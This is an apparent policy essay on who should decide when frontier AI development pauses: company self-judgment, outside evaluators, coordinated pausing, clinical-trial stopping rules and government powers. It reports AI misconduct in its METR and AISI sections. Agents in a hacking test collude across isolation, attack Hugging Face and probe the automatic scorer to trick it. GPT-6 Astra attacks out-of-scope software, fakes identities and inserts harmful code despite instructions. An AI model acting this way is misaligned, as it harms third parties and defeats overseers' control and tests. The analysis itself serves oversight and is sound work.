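Anthropic decided to delay pretraining for at least six weeks, although no incident had prompted it. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Dario Amodei said there had been no credible concern about an incident either, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Most of the delay is for protecting the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft and for improving its alignment.

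Outsiders can see some of what a developer is doing. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how the company moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. But these steps show only how much effort the company is making. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January, and outsiders cannot tell what would satisfy it.

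METR is in a better position to judge than the public, because Anthropic agreed in October to let it assess the company's models and safety practices. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show when the company's security is good enough.

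The 14-day rule is more precise. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to improve future models. Amodei calls the rule a first step, says the period may grow, and wants the law to require a much longer one.

How much the rule slows research depends on how much better the new model is. During the wait, researchers can still use the old one. If the new model would let them work *s* times as fast, they could do 14 days of the old work in 14/*s* days. The rule therefore costs them

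14 × (1 − 1/s) days

for each new model. If the new model makes research 25% faster, the loss is about 3 days. If it doubles the speed, the loss is 7 days, and however good the model is, the loss cannot exceed 14. As a brake this is weak. Its value is mostly that staff get two weeks to examine a model before it begins work on its successor, and that the company has to practise keeping the two kinds of use apart.

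Anthropic also decides which models fall under the rule, because it judges whether a model advances the frontier, whether its training is over, and whether a given project counts as capabilities research. Another of its measures, a pause in the general release of new frontier models, is similarly vague. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the postponed launches to safeguards not yet strong enough to prevent misuse. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic has kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its top-of-the-line Mythos and Fable. These releases may be consistent with the pause, but an outsider can't check without knowing which models it covers.

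### What the written policies say about rivals

Both companies have policies that let competition affect their safety decisions. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

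OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Rodriguez notes that it now allows the company to relax its own safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

The reasoning behind both provisions is sensible. If a dangerous ability is already on the market, one company's restraint protects fewer people and may let a more careless developer take the lead, so justifying a slowdown requires stronger evidence of danger.

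But the provisions are likely to apply just when a slowdown is most needed. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If a few months is not a significant lead, Anthropic's policy would seldom oblige it to pause. If it is, the leading company might be obliged to pause, but only until the company just behind it, which would be free to continue, caught up.

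OpenAI's provision has a different weakness. To use it, OpenAI has to judge that a rival's system is dangerous and poorly protected. A developer may know its own models better than anyone, but it sees a competitor's from outside, and it gains commercially from concluding that the competitor has been careless.

Anthropic's November delay shows that a company can do more than its policy requires. Because the policy did not require the delay, the delay depends on the current views of the company's leaders.

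### Knowledge, speed and the lack of a law

Supporters of self-judgment can point out that a developer has the training records, the unreleased versions of its models and the staff who built them. OpenAI reached its finding about Astra while the model was still in development, and promised that outside testing would follow.

However, access to evidence doesn't guarantee that anyone looks at it. In *The Defender’s Window*, Brockman concedes that the Hugging Face attack showed OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks. Until then, the company had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. Companies judging their own models tend to have the same blind spots they had when designing their tests, and an outsider with equal access might not share them.

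Developers can act faster than outside judges. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI announced in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an alert to its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a small-scale start condition, and it rightly puts the burden of proof on continuing. No ministry or international council could act that fast, and waiting for one would be reckless. But this argument only covers emergency stops, because a decision to resume a large training run doesn't have to be made in half an hour.

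Companies can also act before any parliament does. The 14-day rule, for example, didn't need a vote. Amodei claims that such steps spread through a "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Something like this may have happened in September, when Sam Altman promised, within hours of Amodei's essay, to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

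thezvi likes the recruiting trick but doubts the strategy. To pull others upwards with the most force, Anthropic has to be in front, and being in front pushes everyone to build more powerful systems sooner. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks a race towards them is a poor return for a faster race towards superintelligence. Amodei himself admits that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading.

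### Money and rewritten rules

A developer that judges its own model also sells it. The better OpenAI's Astra was at finding flaws, the more it needed restricting and the more customers would want it. OpenAI regards sales of its models for cyberdefence as a critical revenue stream and has made them a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI gave the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers first, which served both safety and sales reasonably well. It would have faced a harder choice if the evidence had called for withholding the whole model.

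Anthropic has had shareholders to consider since it went public on 19 November, and Amodei describes its delayed launches as costly. Still, its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the six-week delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a company can rule against its own interest. OpenAI had the model ready to sell but held it back after finding that it behaved worse than the one before. Such cases alone are a poor basis for judging companies, though, because companies announce their pauses, while a decision to continue usually leaves no public trace. As a result, nobody can count how often a company saw a warning and carried on.

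Companies can also change the criteria. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its safety levels by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections, without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The change appeared in a marked-up document on the company's website but not in the main summary of revisions. Anthropic replied that its current policy did define how capable a model must be for the fourth level to apply.

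In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework too. Its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that the company had mostly set in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Thresholds are supposed to take effect at that point, which is also when a company has the most to gain from moving them.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends revising safety commitments. He compares early ones to a minimum viable product, a first version that a company releases to learn what is wrong with it. Mature risk management could take decades, so he prefers rough commitments now to rigorous ones that arrive too late. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they settle the questions they have left open.

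He is right that a policy from 2023 could not have foreseen everything. Some of OpenAI's changes in August were clear improvements, such as monitoring all use of Astra with tools. But his argument supports tightening a rule immediately far better than it supports loosening one. A company could stay free to revise its rules as it learns, and remove much of the suspicion, by applying any looser rule only to models it has not yet begun to train. A model that had just reached a threshold would then still be subject to the old rule.

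### What one company's finding cannot do

A company that decides the conditions for a slowdown have been met can bind only itself. Rodriguez points out that if OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors get about a month ahead. She expects pausing to lose a developer more ground as AI takes over more of the research, because a rival whose systems did all of it might make several months' worth of progress in that month. Even at today's pace, a six-week pause would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. A developer that expects to lose its place has a reason to make its condition for starting a slowdown hard to meet and its condition for ending one easy to meet, even if it sincerely wants to be careful.

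The two leading companies reached different conclusions in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training, while Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Yet The Indian Express reported that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would go off the rails from "very low" to "low" that same month. Both companies may have been right, since they were judging different models behind different safeguards. But each used its own standard, and OpenAI's pause did not oblige Anthropic even to explain why the same reasons didn't apply to it.

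## Outside evaluators as judges

An outside evaluator that works with several companies could hold all of them to the same standard. At present, evaluators mostly just report what they find. If the evaluator METR finds a flaw in Anthropic's safeguards, Anthropic decides whether to keep training while it fixes it. METR would become a judge only if a contract or a law required the company to stop training when METR said so. A nonbinding report can still drive customers away or prompt new laws.

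### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a five-step scheme that could give evaluators this power. It begins with tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model from company A can help design a dangerous virus. In the second step, A stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, limits access to any similar models it has already released, and publishes no related research. In the third, the other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.

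In the fourth step, the company whose model failed the test isolates it, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the work. In the last step, the companies resume once they reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold harder to pass than the test that triggered the pause.

They leave open how dangerous a model must be and which other models count as "similar". If company A has already stopped, and company B trained its model with as much compute but on different data, A will say that the two models are similar and B will say that they are not. Someone has to settle that dispute, and their decision determines how much of the industry stops.

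The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody | Each developer |
| Agreement among developers | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
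| Legal duty | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

The evaluator is the judge only in the version with a shared auditor. The version that relies on public pressure is roughly what exists today. An agreement among developers would bind them more firmly than public pressure does, but a company could pay the penalty and carry on, and competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor offers about the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept.

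In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could do the job, ARC Evals, which soon became METR. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and says that METR did not yet have formal arrangements with any company. For METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR is now a shared auditor in most respects, but it has no power to make a company pause.

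### Competition for clients and lawsuits over pauses

If developers can choose among auditors, a strict auditor may lose its clients to a lenient one. A single shared auditor avoids this but exposes the whole industry to one organisation's blind spots. Alaga and Schuett also consider a version with several auditors, in which failing any auditor's test would pause every developer. They warn that a company that has fallen behind might welcome a failed test because the pause would give it time to catch up.

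A better reply is to keep several auditors but stop companies from choosing or paying them. Good evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire the private auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories also polluted less. Nobody can directly measure whether an AI model is safe, the way an inspector can remeasure smoke, so the repeat check would have to be a second team running its own tests.

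The other worry is that developers could sue auditors. Alaga and Schuett think a pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. If a pause costs a company $500 million and the auditor sees a 2% chance that a court will make it pay, ordering the pause costs the auditor $10 million in expectation, while approving the model costs it nothing. METR, which is well funded for a non-profit, raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so a few such cases could bankrupt it. An auditor in this position would lean towards approval even if nobody ever sued.

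The companies could agree in advance not to sue auditors over findings made in good faith, and to take disputes to a panel of experts that can overturn a pause quickly. That agreement would not bind shareholders and customers, so protecting auditors from their lawsuits has to be done by law. The protection should not cover dishonest or reckless findings. Otherwise, a company would have no remedy against an auditor who shut it down to help a rival. Auditors face less risk of being sued when the law requires companies to pause, because the regulator gives the order and the auditor only advises.

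### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei proposed in September that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the resulting models. He sees this access as the step that would let others verify a promise to slow down, and in November he asked for a law requiring it. He did not propose letting evaluators stop a training run.

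He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so the examiners work inside it to get that information. But bank examiners are public officials. The bank can't choose or remove them, and their agency can give it orders. Even these powers may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as comparable banks. The examiners had found many of the problems, but their superiors had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

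Anthropic gave the first team access on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

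Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms took some bargaining, judging by a Reuters report days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. Other evaluators have less independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

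Six people may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that a team this small will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. He sells security services, so he may favour more auditing in general, but large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, which supports his argument.

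OpenAI's version is much narrower. Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo's six people have four months. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests and may not publish results about models used only internally.

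Apollo's publishing terms are fairly good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers would know that something is missing, but not what it is.

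Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, says that the companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. He is plainly right about OpenAI, where, as he points out, the evaluators are there for short pilots, have no access to the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the main task Amodei had in mind. Mowshowitz also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired and who see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They have reason to be hostile, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the work with METR is narrower than METR had proposed.

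The charge is weaker against Anthropic. METR's access there has a few stated exceptions, and an ordinary employee might not see everything they cover either. The exception for architecture could still matter, because a change in a model's design can make its written reasoning less informative, and an evaluator who doesn't know about the change may keep trusting that reasoning.

### What METR could establish about the Hugging Face attack

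METR had already shown that outsiders with good access can find out a lot in little time. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face when they were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skills. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

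On the first visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted in its private reports that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied another 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates. The investigators then took 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A judge would need to make a similar check in every case, because a company can mislead an outsider without lying by choosing which records to hand over.

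The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR says the analysis agents made errors that it did not notice for some time, and that they often sided with the agent whose transcript they were reading. One analysis did not make clear that an attempt to slip harmful code into Hugging Face's software was malicious. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

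The agreed scope excluded the questions most important for judging an end condition. METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would work. It also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI restarted its largest RL run two days after the report appeared, and no one could have judged from the report whether that was safe. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the fuller inquiry METR wants, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test the proposed remedies. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

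OpenAI could also remove any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the engagement. METR says nothing else important to the conclusions was removed, except where the report notes it. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates air crashes. METR admits it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing choices, though it stands by its conclusions.

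### What outside testers concluded about GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the model attacked software outside the scope of a simulated security test. It created fake identities to deceive developers and inserted harmful code into shared software. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked software outside that scope.

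AISI concluded that the model might try the same thing outside a simulation. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such behaviour, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of what customers would see. It also could not tell how much the model had changed its behaviour because it recognised the simulation. This fits Rodriguez's account that testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe.

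There is no public sign that any of this changed OpenAI's decision. The findings appeared at the end of September, after the release, and include no judgment on whether OpenAI should have gone ahead. METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but none for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have privately considered AISI's results, perhaps when setting its safeguards. If the testers had been judges and the company had carried the burden of proof, a finding of "we cannot determine" would have been enough to delay the release.

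The timing was similar for the next model. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had each broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra had by then been on sale for two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested an earlier version and that the public one has stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits of the test, including that no human defenders were watching the network and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These caveats would matter a lot to a judge applying a threshold for cyberattacks, but the judge won't have time to hear arguments about them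 if the results arrive after the launch.

### The committee that can end a clinical trial

Medicine has long used outside experts to judge results while the work is still going on. In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting the placebo, but a data monitoring committee does. Its members are doctors and statisticians with no stake in the product, who review the results at set points and can recommend stopping the trial. The sponsor usually isn't formally bound by the recommendation, but it would have to justify ignoring it to regulators and ethics boards, so in practice it usually complies.

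The committee cannot simply stop when the results first look convincing. By convention, a difference between the two groups is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A committee that applied this test at five points during a trial would have about a 14% chance of finding an effect at some point even if the drug did nothing. In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a rule that demands very strong evidence early on and relaxes as the data come in. With five equally spaced looks, the committee stops at look *k* if

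z ≥ 2.04 × √(5/k)

where *z* is the size of the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much such a difference varies by chance. The chance of a false finding over all five looks is then 5%.

| Look | Share of the data collected | *z* needed to stop | Chance of a difference this large at that look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
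| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Suppose that at the second look, 60 of 400 patients on the drug have died and 90 of 400 on the placebo, which gives a *z* of about 2.7. That is above the 1.96 required in a one-off test, so the drug seems to work, but the trial continues because the rule requires 3.23 at the second look. The same *z* at the third look would be high enough to stop the trial.

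Committees that monitor clinical trials often need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial of hormone treatment in more than 16,000 women, set a lower threshold for harm. In 2002 its committee recommended stopping because the evidence on breast cancer had crossed that threshold and the overall risks seemed to exceed the benefits. The women stopped taking the pills after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5.

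Two features of these committees would suit AI well. They have access to results that outsiders and competitors can't see, and they follow a rule that everyone accepts before the data arrive. Such a rule would have prevented the later argument about whether METR should count cheating as failure. The lesson about repeated looks also applies, so a judge should count a developer's failed attempts as well as the pass.

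The stopping boundaries themselves do not transfer from drug trials to AI. They depend on evidence accumulating about one unchanging treatment, whereas a developer alters the model between tests. A trial also has a placebo group, but there is no second world without frontier AI to use for comparison. An AI model may detect that it is being tested, which a drug can't do. And a drug that fails its trial stays off the market, but when one AI company stops, its competitors can continue unless the same judge can stop them too.

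### What would make an evaluator independent

The judge must not depend on the company it judges for its position. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and several of OpenAI's agreements last weeks or months, so an evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to favor the company. A public body could appoint evaluators for fixed terms, or assign them at random from an approved list, as in Gujarat. Lifland and colleagues' risk ceiling relies on several outside assessors, who would need the same protection.

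Pay matters for the same reason, though refusing it helps less than one might expect. METR's *Featured Research* says that the organisation takes no compensation for its evaluations but does accept access and free use of models. In the Hugging Face investigation, the free use was worth about $400,000 over six days. METR could buy that elsewhere if it had to, but it could not buy access to OpenAI's transcripts, and its remark about discouraging future invitations suggests that access influences it more than money does. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure, because the company could no longer shut METR out by not inviting it back.

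That right should let the evaluator choose which records to see, but the evaluator then has a duty to protect them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they got nothing sensitive. Companies will cite such incidents to justify keeping secrets, and they will have a point. An evaluator with an employee's access therefore needs roughly the same level of security as a developer.

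A right to publish is useful only if the evaluator can use it before the decision. Anthropic's narrow, predefined categories for removing information are a good model, and a law could add that no release or restart may go ahead until the finding is published. For urgent or secret matters, the evaluator could report to a regulator first. Legal protection has to cover the company's employees as well as the evaluator. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired had worked closely on METR's investigation, and the stated reason for firing them was that they had improperly shared information in an outside safety collaboration. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

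Illinois's SB 315 would have outside auditors examine the largest developers, and California's AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with a state agency that also takes reports of misconduct. Mandatory audits prevent a company from keeping outsiders away altogether, and a register makes it riskier for an auditor to be dishonest. But if the company still picks and pays its auditor, the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits remains. An audit of whether a company followed its own rules last year also doesn't settle whether it may start its next training run. For an auditor to decide that, the law would have to require the auditor's approval before the run begins.

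## National governments as judge

A government can give an auditor's finding legal force, or it can make the finding itself. In June 2026 the US government made its own finding and used a law written for exports to cut off access to two Anthropic models for 18 days. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law designed for AI that would let an agency stop a training run as well as a release.

### From aviation rules to a speed limit

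Amodei's plan was milder in June, when his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft. In the United States, a new type of airliner needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers. Amodei wanted mandatory tests of frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse a model's release. Anthropic's summary, which has the same title, adds fines that depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

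The June summary mentions blocking deployment but not blocking training. The November essay covers both. The fullest account of its provisions is in HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion column hostile to the company. Developers would have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and the government could forbid either.

Two of Amodei's five principles would slow development directly. One is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help build its successors. An agency could lengthen this wait substantially, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety work. The other is a set of capability thresholds, which he prefers to a cap on compute. The agency would decide which safeguards each threshold requires, and could block a model even if it posed no imminent danger. According to HotAir, the agency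 Amodei has in mind is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department.

Congress would thus write the criterion in general terms, and the agency would set the numerical thresholds, judge each model and order the consequence. The companies, embedded evaluators and licensed private testers would help the agency gather evidence, but it would share none of its other tasks. There is a good reason to give one agency so much power, since thresholds will need changing more often than Congress can pass laws. But this leaves most of the hard decisions to officials who have not yet been appointed.

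They would have to decide, for instance, what "significantly more capable" means. Suppose the wait applies to any model that scores at least 10% higher than the one before it. A company could train five models, each scoring 4% higher than the last, and end up about 22% above where it started without ever waiting. The agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed the wait.

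The threshold rule also needs an end condition. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei's wording, under which the agency would block models that pass a threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Nobody knows how to determine how much safety corresponds to a given gain in capability, so the agency would face all the difficulties of measuring safety research. Congress would also have to decide whether a company may keep training while it appeals. If training takes three months and an appeal takes six, a company allowed to continue will finish the model before it loses the case.

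### How much the waiting period would slow

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to estimate how much a wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). In that model, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is longer than the wait because companies have to wait again for each new AI model. It is still short because researchers can meanwhile use the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

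Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. At 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, since the delay per day of waiting was 2.6 days for the 14-day wait and seems to shrink as the wait grows. These figures come from a single forecasting model, but if they are roughly right, the agency's power to lengthen the wait matters more than the initial 60 or 90 days Congress would set.

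A legal wait also treats rivals more evenly than a voluntary one. If one company finishes a model in March and another finishes an equally good one in May, both wait 75 days and the first keeps its two-month lead. But Chinese developers would not have to wait. Amodei estimates the American lead over them at six to twelve months at most, and a 126-day delay could use up about a third of a twelve-month lead or two-thirds of a six-month one.

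### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. Mythos 5 was the stronger version, and Fable 5 had extra safeguards for public use. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

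The first evidence came from another company. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. If so, the danger did not justify restricting Fable alone, although it might have justified restricting the other models too.

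Members of Congress wanted to know who had judged the risk. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the White House before the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, would not confirm the report, according to S&P Global. He denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments, pointing to CAISI, a Commerce Department body that can test frontier models. CAISI's existence partly answers the objection that governments lack the expertise to judge these models, but outsiders can't tell how far its tests shaped this decision.

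The legal basis was weaker. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the department's letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation, meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services, that lets officials tell a company that specific exports need a licence. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether either covers a model that stays on American computers while people use it over the internet. The department may have been regulating access to answers the model had not yet generated, and its own export bureau has said that such potential access doesn't count as a release. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*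 calls the government's authority unsettled.

The restriction ended in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reported. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had added safeguards against the weakness Amazon found, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

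Lutnick also cited promises from Anthropic as reasons to lift the restriction. In a letter quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, he said the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of future models. Those promises may be valuable, but they are not evidence that Fable was safe on 30 June. The government lifted the restriction partly in exchange for a say over Anthropic's future models.

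A company on bad terms with the government has a weak bargaining position. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. The reports don't show that this dispute influenced the export order. But without a published criterion, neither side could prove whether it had, so Amodei was right to ask for protection against political favouritism in his June essay.

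Competition with China can distort the judgment too. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that the government had approved Fable partly to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". That is a legitimate aim for a commerce secretary but a poor one for a safety judge, because it is a reason to approve nearly every American model. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up. In September he dismissed the calls for pacing with the words "whoever wins AI, wins". An official he can fire would find it hard to tell him that a slowdown must continue. Congress could reduce the pressure by setting in law how much risk the country will accept for the sake of its lead, so that the agency would judge only the size of the risk.

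The government's control over GPT-5.6 was even looser. In June the White House asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small number of government-approved partners, again because of its capabilities. Gold describes this as a request and mentions no legal order, threshold or condition for lifting the limit. OpenAI complied but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Altman didn't object to extensive safety testing, but he did object to the government "picking the customers". A company can't appeal against such a request or show that it has met its terms, and the public can't tell whether the limit ended because the model had become safer or because the government had lost interest.

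In neither case did the government forbid Anthropic or OpenAI to train the next model.

### Powers that exist in December 2026

The European Commission has the clearest legal powers over frontier models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

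A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides whether to act. A company that disagrees can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. These powers would be enough for a start condition that concerns products. They fit a slowdown less well, because the strongest remedy is to remove a model from the European market. A developer in California could lose its European customers and still use the model to build a successor.

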